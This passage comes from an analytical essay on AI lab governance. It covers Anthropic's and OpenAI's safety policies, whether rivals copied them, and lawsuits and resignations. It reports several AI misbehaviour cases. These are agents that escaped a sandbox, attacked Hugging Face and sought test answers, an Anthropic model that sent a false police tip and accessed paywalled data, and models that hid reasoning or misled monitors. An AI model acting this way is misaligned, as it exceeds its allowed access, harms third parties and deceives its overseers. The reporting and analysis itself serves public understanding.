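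The attorneys general set conditions in return for not objecting. On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

On paper, these rules are stronger than Anthropic's in two respects. First, the committee can stop a release directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees must act through directors. Second, public officials negotiated OpenAI's conditions and can try to enforce them, while Anthropic's arrangements depend mostly on the people who are part of them.

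The Foundation is less independent than this suggests, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She considers the settlement better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. But she says outsiders can hardly tell how well the settlement works because OpenAI has to publish so little. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

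### Does profit win in the end?

Anyone who thinks public shareholders would override a lab's mission has to explain how they could do so without a majority of votes. Meta is one example of shareholders getting their way without one. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the company's votes, and in 2022 he kept spending heavily on virtual reality while investors complained. In late October the shares fell about 24 percent in a day. Two weeks later Meta announced 11,000 layoffs, and Zuckerberg soon declared a "year of efficiency". He changed course on costs even though shareholders could not outvote him. But he also kept the virtual reality project going, so a founder with enough votes can protect something he cares about, at least while the rest of the business makes money.

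Anthropic is more exposed than Meta was, because it will probably need more capital. To raise another $100 billion at $83 a share, it would have to issue 1.2 billion new shares, nearly 7 percent of the company. At $120 it would need about 830 million. Raising money at a lower price shrinks the stakes of existing shareholders more, including those of employees whom rivals are trying to hire. The founders would keep all their votes but could still have fewer researchers and a smaller computing budget.

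There is also a good case that mission governance can withstand public shareholders. The New York Times Company has had them for more than half a century, while a family trust elects most of its directors, and the paper has remained serious through some very bad years for the industry. Ritter's figures also suggest that investors don't mind giving up votes. Technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. The share structure may not have caused the difference, because founders with the most promising companies can demand the most control.

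Public companies also have to disclose more. Anthropic must now report its finances every quarter and can be sued over misleading statements, which makes it harder to hide how much it spends or how fast it is growing. The public learned from a prospectus that Anthropic had reached the research-automation threshold. But securities law protects investors, so companies must disclose a danger mainly when it could affect the share price.

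Guardians of a mission can also do harm by holding firm. Legal scholars at Harvard call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk" and warn that such guardians may hurt investors and bring about the opposite of what they want (Fortune, 2026). When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board decided to stop sales in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there, and the board sued Unilever. An AI trust could fail in a similar way if it stopped a careful release and the best researchers left for a company with no such trust.

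Anthropic has not yet clearly put profit ahead of its mission, but it has not faced a hard test either. The company has been public only since November, its revenue is still growing fast, and its shares rose on the day it announced the training delay. The founders' voting power makes its future conduct easier to judge. If growth stalls and Anthropic releases a model before its safeguards are ready, the founders may say that competition or the need for money forced them to, but they cannot say that shareholders outvoted them.

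## Have rivals copied the safety practices, and did the race speed up?

The founders' control affects only what Anthropic does, and other companies build most frontier models. Anthropic's influence on those companies could matter more than its own restraint, for good if its example makes them more careful or for harm if its products make them hurry.

If the race to the top works, a safety practice should appear first at the safety-motivated lab, spread to rivals that no law obliges to adopt it, and keep the part that made it useful. The last condition matters because a rival can easily copy the name of a practice and leave out whatever takes time or money.

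OpenAI published its first scaling policy three months after Anthropic did, and it released a coding agent, Codex CLI, about seven weeks after Anthropic previewed Claude Code. A supporter who counts the policy as evidence of Anthropic's influence should also count the coding agent as evidence that Anthropic sped up the race. In both cases, OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or both companies may have responded to the same circumstances.

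| Practice | First | Follower | Gap | What else could explain the follower's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling policy | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | 3 months | A request from the British government |
| Safety report published with a new model | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic, July 2023 | 4 months | An existing custom among researchers |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, pledge in September 2026 | OpenAI, programme in November 2026 | 2 months | The White House Accord |
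| Publishing pretraining loss | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, December 2026 | 12 days | Public calls from outsiders |

### Scaling policies and their weakening

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed on December 18 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI kept the commitment to hold back models that were too risky. Under its first version, it could not release a model if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards above "medium", or keep developing the model if it rated that risk above "high". Google DeepMind left itself more choice about what to do if its safeguards weren't ready in time.

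Anthropic's example was one of several pressures on rivals to publish safety policies. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea and advised Anthropic on it. The British government asked the leading companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI had said in October that it was working on one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, when they were due, and California law has required such policies since January 2026.

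Meta's policy is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic influenced Meta directly, though officials can more easily ask for a policy once some company has written one. OpenAI's policy is better evidence of direct influence. Anthropic probably led companies to write these policies sooner and with clearer rules, but OpenAI would probably have written something anyway.

Labs could also copy each other in weakening their safety rules. Anthropic added a footnote about less careful rivals to its policy in October 2024, and OpenAI added a similar clause six months later. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. Anthropic's policy had never tracked it that way, so OpenAI also had its own reasons for loosening its rules. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but OpenAI kept its rule for "Critical" models and paused some development under it that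 August.

So the order of events is consistent with some weakening of safety commitments having spread between companies in 2025, but not with the most important change having spread that way. Both companies could have written their clauses about rivals because of competition, without either copying the other. The effect on reputation is harder to observe. Once the company best known for safety has dropped a promise, another company can drop a similar one and expect less criticism.

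### Risk reports

Anthropic cannot take credit for the basic practice of publishing a safety report with a new model. OpenAI published a long one with GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before Anthropic published a comparable document with Claude 2. Google researchers had proposed short "model cards" years earlier.

Anthropic has a better claim to have introduced the company-wide risk report, which covers both released and unreleased models and argues for a conclusion about the total danger. It published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and made regular reports part of its policy in February 2026. By October 2026, METR had reviewed several of them, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI now writes what it calls safety cases, which serve a similar purpose by giving a structured argument that a training run is acceptably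 safe. But California began requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in January 2026, so a rival's report after that date may reflect the law more than Anthropic's example.

Embarrassing disclosures can help show whether a copied safety practice has kept its substance. In a risk update on Claude Mythos, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8 percent of the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) to the reward function, which scores its behaviour in training. A model that is rewarded or penalised for its written reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company harshly for this but thanks it for reporting the error. A rival could copy the format of these reports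 but leave out such errors, and outsiders would see two similar documents.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's influence is easiest to see in outside oversight. On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" and called on every company to do the same. Altman committed OpenAI to similar oversight that day, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Both men were under pressure from Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack, but that pressure does not explain why Altman chose the same remedy so quickly.

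Anthropic followed its promise with a partnership with Accenture on September 18. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, whose staff had been working on their assessment there since August.

On November 16 OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will study how models work internally.

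These investigations are serious, but several researchers told NPR that they fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

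Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He suspects that the company is retreating to the Accord, which is the weaker commitment. If so, Altman pledged to adopt the practice within hours, but OpenAI weakened it over the next two months. Any similar programme at Google or Meta will be harder to credit to Anthropic, because those companies signed the Accord too. Anthropic may have influenced the Accord, since the companies signed it 17 days after Amodei's essay, but nobody has published its drafting history.

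### Pauses and pretraining loss

OpenAI announced a broad slowdown before Anthropic did, though Anthropic had called in June for the industry to slow or suspend development. Altman said in late July that companies might have to slow down voluntarily. On August 18, more than three weeks before Amodei's essay, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes this as slowing the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs. OpenAI's leaders later said that a pause in September had significantly hurt its competitive position, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026).

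An accident explains OpenAI's pause better than Anthropic's example does. But the idea of a coordinated slowdown was not Anthropic's alone either. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported the day before Amodei's essay that Altman had discussed one with his staff. (OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.)

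In November OpenAI went first again, with a measurement that labs usually keep secret. Pretraining loss is a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. For a text of N tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If it gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, the same as if there were always two equally likely continuations. A better model has a lower loss.

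Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) grants that publishing them gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but considers shared safety measures more urgent. He proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that no company would cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects further transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

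Loss alone is not enough to measure whether the race sped up. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that 22-point gap is about 19 months of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Loss is also difficult to compare between companies, because their models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1.2 on an average word. If one uses an average of 1.5 tokens per word and the other uses 2, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6.

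*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so an unadjusted limit would make its models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff answered that they could adjust for this. A more serious objection came from a commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, who thinks a lab could easily worsen its score on purpose while barely harming the abilities it cares about.

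Outsiders asked Anthropic to publish its own data. Anthropic had recently redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about Anthropic's pace, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Nathan Calvin suspected this evidence included loss figures. On December 4, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and says he is "responding in kind".

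Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Labs under such a limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods. Both objections also apply to Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay.

The curve ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model is clearly more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The six-week delay applies to pretraining the generation after these models, so Anthropic loses less from the delay if it can sell the November model in the meantime.

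In this exchange OpenAI set the example and Anthropic, the safety-motivated lab, followed. Pachocki linked to Amodei's essay when he wrote of shared measures, which is evidence that the essay contributed, and a supporter can say that this is the race to the top at work. But if Anthropic gets credit both when rivals copy it and when it copies them, no sequence of events could count against the claim that it influences them. OpenAI deserves most of the credit for this practice, and Anthropic deserves some for matching it in 12 days.

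### Did Anthropic speed up the field?

Many early supporters believed that Anthropic would stay slightly behind the frontier. According to a 2024 discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei had given the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never firmly promised this in public, and it has since held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

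Rivals have released products similar to some of Anthropic's. Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, and OpenAI released its own computer-using agent, Operator, three months later. Google introduced a coding agent for the command line four months after Claude Code. But OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and Anthropic followed five months later, so products spread in both directions. Anthropic can also speed up rivals more directly, when their engineers use Claude. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools. Nobody outside the companies knows how much time those tools saved.

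The effect on staff is just as hard to measure. Coxon trained models at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. Amodei credits this recruiting advantage with pushing rivals to improve their safety practices, but here it also brought Anthropic a skilled person to work on pretraining. Coxon had done the same work at OpenAI, so his move affected the pace of the field less than it affected which company advanced. Anthropic's hiring speeds up the field mainly when it attracts people who would otherwise not have worked on frontier models.

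Some of Anthropic's investors would otherwise have backed OpenAI or Google. While chips are scarce, Anthropic's purchases also leave fewer for rivals. Over several years, however, large orders give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, and Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments must have some such effect. Progress also depends on more than chips. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that the company had trained most of this year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations each. If much of Anthropic's progress comes from better methods, it speeds up rivals most when those methods leak or when rivals see from its results what is possible.

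OpenAI provides much better evidence for the acceleration objection than Anthropic does. Its founders started the company partly because they feared leaving AI to Google, and its release of ChatGPT led Google and many others to hurry. The other two most visible responses to a rival were to DeepSeek and to Google's Gemini 3. Anthropic's founders helped build GPT-3 before they left OpenAI, so the objection applies more strongly to them than to Anthropic itself.

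### What the trend lines show

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete shows a 40 percent speedup in October 2024. Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models and reinforcement learning, though the April speedup also came a month after Anthropic released Claude 3, its first model to rival OpenAI's best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four capability measures and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures.

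As nostalgebraist pointed out, the 2024 speedup came from OpenAI, not Anthropic. The press reported on OpenAI's reasoning research in November 2023, before Claude 3 was released. Anthropic could have made OpenAI hurry to finish that research, but is unlikely to have caused it. The earlier pace is even simpler to explain, because much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from increasing pretraining a million-fold, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

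OpenAI's published loss figures have also begun to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz observes that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the trend is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set, taken from its own code, is small.

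If the change is real, Anthropic's lead probably did not cause it. The chart shows release dates, and companies pretrain models months before releasing them, so OpenAI would have done much of the work behind the change before or during Anthropic's speedup in late 2025.

A rough way to estimate Anthropic's direct effect is to delete its models from the record and see when another company reached the same score. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 within about a week, so this method suggests that Anthropic advanced the public frontier by about a week. In September, when GPT-6 Astra was ahead, deleting Anthropic's models would not have changed the frontier.

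This probably understates the effect, because the method assumes that OpenAI would have worked at the same speed without a close competitor. But it could also overstate the effect, since Anthropic's researchers and chips might otherwise have gone to OpenAI. None of these figures measures how much the competition itself speeds everyone up, which is the main concern of Anthropic's critics.

### Data that could separate influence from acceleration

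Rivals' internal schedules would be the most useful evidence on both questions. They would provide direct evidence of acceleration if OpenAI moved a release forward in the week after a Claude launch, and of influence on safety practices if it added weeks of safety testing after Anthropic published a risk report. Both could happen in the same year, and the schedules would show how many weeks earlier the release came and how many weeks of testing were added.

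Loss curves would help if every company measured loss on the same text, corrected for differences in tokenization, and dated each model by the end of its pretraining. If loss began falling faster at every company at the same time, that would point to a shared cause, such as AI help with research. If it began falling faster first at Anthropic and then at companies that hired its staff or copied its methods, that would support the objection that safety-motivated labs speed up the race.

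Anthropic's training delay is also a small natural experiment. If the company has been pushing its rivals to hurry, some of them should relax their schedules while it waits. If its example makes them careful, some should postpone their own training runs. Outsiders would see a slowdown in either case, so rivals would have to disclose what they did with the time for anyone to tell which explanation is right. If they carry on as planned, Anthropic affects them less than either its supporters or its critics believe.

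## What do court records, leaks and insiders reveal?

Companies rarely publish their internal schedules or their reasons for changing them. A court can force them to hand over such records, and employees sometimes describe them without permission. Labs' private reasoning matters because many of their public acts fit several motives. An email between two executives in the week of a delay might show the motive for it.

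A message written before a dispute is usually better evidence than testimony given years later, because the writer did not yet know which motive would look best in court. The intended reader also matters. People flatter themselves even in diaries, but an email to the other side in a negotiation is also written partly to get better terms.

### How a private email becomes public

In an American civil lawsuit, a pretrial process called *discovery* lets each side demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath in *depositions*. The parties normally agree to keep sensitive material confidential, so most of what they exchange never reaches the public. Material becomes public mainly when one side files it with the court or shows it to a jury. A judge can still seal a filed document, but California's federal courts require compelling reasons to seal evidence central to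 a case.

Attorney-client *privilege* protects confidential discussions between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. A company can't hide a fact by telling it to a lawyer, but it can withhold its executives' conversation with lawyers about what to do. Lawyers are likely to be present when a lab decides whether to release a dangerous model, so privilege may cover some of the most interesting conversations. If the two sides settle a lawsuit, whatever they have not yet filed in court usually stays private.

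Readers therefore tend to see fragments. The public *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, for example, jumps from the cover page to page 128.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, sued it in 2024. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he accused Altman and Brockman of shifting to moneymaking without his knowledge. Musk included old emails in his court filings, and OpenAI published others in response. Each side chose emails that helped its case, but the two sets together give a fuller record than either would alone.

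In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". OpenAI did not exist yet, so these emails are good evidence that its founders did not invent the danger later as marketing. They are weaker evidence of how much Altman cared, because he was courting a rich donor who already feared AI. They also support critics in one respect, since developing AI before Google was part of the plan from the first message.

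Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should share its research for the time being, because that helped with recruitment, but become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup". So the founders privately expected to give up openness, which the public took to be a principle. Someone who feared misuse would also want to keep dangerous research secret, so the exchange doesn't show that they planned to get rich.

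In 2017 OpenAI's founders negotiated over creating a for-profit company that could pay for more computing power. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that these terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying with a nonprofit.

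This exchange is strong evidence that Musk did not object to a for-profit OpenAI as such, at least while he expected to run it. It is also decent evidence that two founders worried about one person controlling a very powerful AI, though they were bargaining over their own shares at the same time. At the trial nine years later, Altman said that Musk's proposed split had not reflected the other founders' work, and that he wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman was a defendant by then and had a strong reason to describe the quarrel as being about loyalty, but his testimony confirms that the founders argued about ownership as well as safety.

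In his diary that autumn, Brockman asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars, and wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. OpenAI published longer extracts and said that Musk's lawyers had taken the lines out of context. The diary shows that Brockman thought about personal wealth while deciding the future of a charity, and that he saw a moral problem. It can't show which consideration prevailed, since people write down many thoughts they never act on.

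Musk left the board in 2018, after proposing that OpenAI join his car company, Tesla. In December of that year he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". So he understood early on that a charity funded by donations could not keep up with Google. He may still have objected in good faith to the particular company the others built without him.

The emails are most useful for judging the restraint claim. Within two years, the leaders of a lab founded to make AI safe were arguing mainly about who would own and control it. This fits Benton's view that the incentives overwhelm good intentions, although only four people took part in the argument and one had an unusually strong wish to be in charge.

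### Sutskever on the 2023 crisis

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on October 1, 2025. He confirmed that before the board fired Altman in November 2023, he had sent a 52-page memo only to its independent directors. In the memo he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

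Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the stories with the people they were about. He told the lawyers he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters. The deposition is good evidence of why he acted but much weaker evidence that Altman lied. It also supports the independent review's conclusion that the board fired Altman over trust rather than a dangerous model.

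In one exchange that bears directly on restraint, executives told OpenAI's board that the company would collapse without Altman and that this would betray its mission. Sutskever recalled that Helen Toner, a director who studied AI policy, answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Few people at any lab have gone on record as willing to accept that outcome. Toner left the board within days.

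Sutskever also described a call that weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He opposed the idea. He testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement", according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* in The Information. The talks soon collapsed over what he called practical obstacles. Sutskever thought that the other directors were much more supportive than he was and that Toner had suggested the merger. She publicly denied both, Marketing AI Institute reports. According to press reports from 2023, the board had approached Amodei, who declined.

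The witnesses agree on little except that the two companies talked. Even if Anthropic's leaders were excited about a merger, their excitement wouldn't show whether they were motivated by safety or ambition. A merger would have removed a competitor from the race, which someone worried about safety should want, and put Anthropic's leaders in charge of the leading lab, which an ambitious person would want. A message that Amodei sent his co-founders that weekend would be better evidence than Sutskever's memory of their tone, but nobody has published one.

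A judge also ordered Sutskever to hand over a second memo, about Brockman, and to answer more questions, according to a report republished by NetEase. The public would probably have learned very little of this without Musk's lawsuit.

### How Musk's case ended

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its finding and dismissed his claims. According to The Free Press Journal, Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021.

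The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, as Fortune noted in its report on the verdict. The verdict therefore isn't evidence either way on whether OpenAI kept its promises. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that Musk would struggle, because the date he learned of the plans is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. An appeal would add few documents in any case, since appeals courts work from the existing record.

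OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He has owned a rival AI company since 2023, so they may well have been right. But his motives mainly affect which pages he chose to show, not what other people wrote in 2017.

During the trial, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reopen his agreement with OpenAI about its restructuring. The coalition argued in *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026) that the testimony had revealed new governance failures. Six months later, Bonta sued OpenAI over a different problem.

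### The Hugging Face break-in and California's suit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, got out and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to the test.

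California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his lawyers say the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. They also say OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, broke its own internal policies, and admitted to them that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

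An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The reply has some merit, since Anthropic's models have also acted without permission. But accidents at other labs do not explain why OpenAI had to learn of the Hugging Face hack from the victim.

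The gap between 80 and 27 makes OpenAI look less than candid. How serious that is depends on the other incidents, because "lost control" could cover anything from an agent that opened a forbidden web page to one that broke into a company. The state has not proved its case, and "lost control" is its lawyers' description of what OpenAI admitted.

The fines may be small, depending on how a court counts violations. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta is suing both the company and the OpenAI Foundation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person a company misled, which could make the total enormous. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works.

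For the wider dispute, the records matter more than the money. Bonta's lawyers allege that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Missed signs would show that its monitoring was poor, but ignored signs would be direct evidence against the restraint claim, because somebody would have known and carried on. Logs of the alerts and staff messages about them could show which it was. Test schedules could show whether managers had refused a request for more time or better isolation. Because the Foundation is a defendant, the state can also ask for the minutes of its safety committee. If the committee heard about the earlier escapes and did nothing, its power to halt a release is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

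The state has had trouble getting such records so far. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, because they could help other attackers. Now that there is a lawsuit, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over more, but the case could settle first, and much of what OpenAI hands over could stay under seal.

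Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed a second lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from their models. The incidents they list include an Anthropic model sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police and accessing paywalled Georgia vote counts.

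The nonprofits' evidence is mostly public statements by the companies and their leaders, so the complaint adds little about private reasoning. It would become more useful if the nonprofits could demand the same kinds of documents from all five companies. They may not get that far, because private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property through the conduct they complain about, and a judge could dismiss the case before discovery starts.

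### People who resigned

Jacob Coxon is an unusually valuable witness because he trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned in September, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake.

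Coxon says in Chivers (2026), *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, that Anthropic races to get there first because it believes it is the only responsible lab. If he is right, sincere concern about safety is one reason the company moves faster, and evidence of sincerity could even support the acceleration objection. Coxon was well placed to hear how colleagues justified their pace, but less well placed to know why the chief executive chose it.

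Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of this within the next decade. Coxon's claim is harder to dismiss as a leaver's grievance when someone who stayed confirms it. But Hubinger was confirming the danger, and his reply is not evidence that Anthropic is irresponsible. He presumably would not work there if he thought it was.

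Some readers took even this as advertising. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted in August that, according to The Information, some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings. They would have had no reason to want this if talk of extinction reliably raised the company's value. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. The evidence is modest because these investors are unnamed and have money at stake.

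David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reported that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson is worth listening to because he would know what his colleagues had left out of the reports. But "broken" is a judgment that outsiders can't check. If he named a finding that managers had removed from a report, outsiders could ask OpenAI about it.

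### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.

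Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforces strictly only when the information embarrasses it. How OpenAI treated employees outside the safety teams who shared similar information without permission would be much better evidence than the written rule, which would not settle this alone. If OpenAI fired them too, its account becomes much more believable, and if it only warned them, the researchers' account does. An employment lawsuit could bring out records of those cases, but companies often settle such suits, partly to keep such records private.

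The dismissals also affect how much evidence comes out later. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who are now unsure what they can safely tell an outside evaluator will probably say less.

### Anonymous sources

On November 24 Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the labs. They said these models were difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors.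 Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

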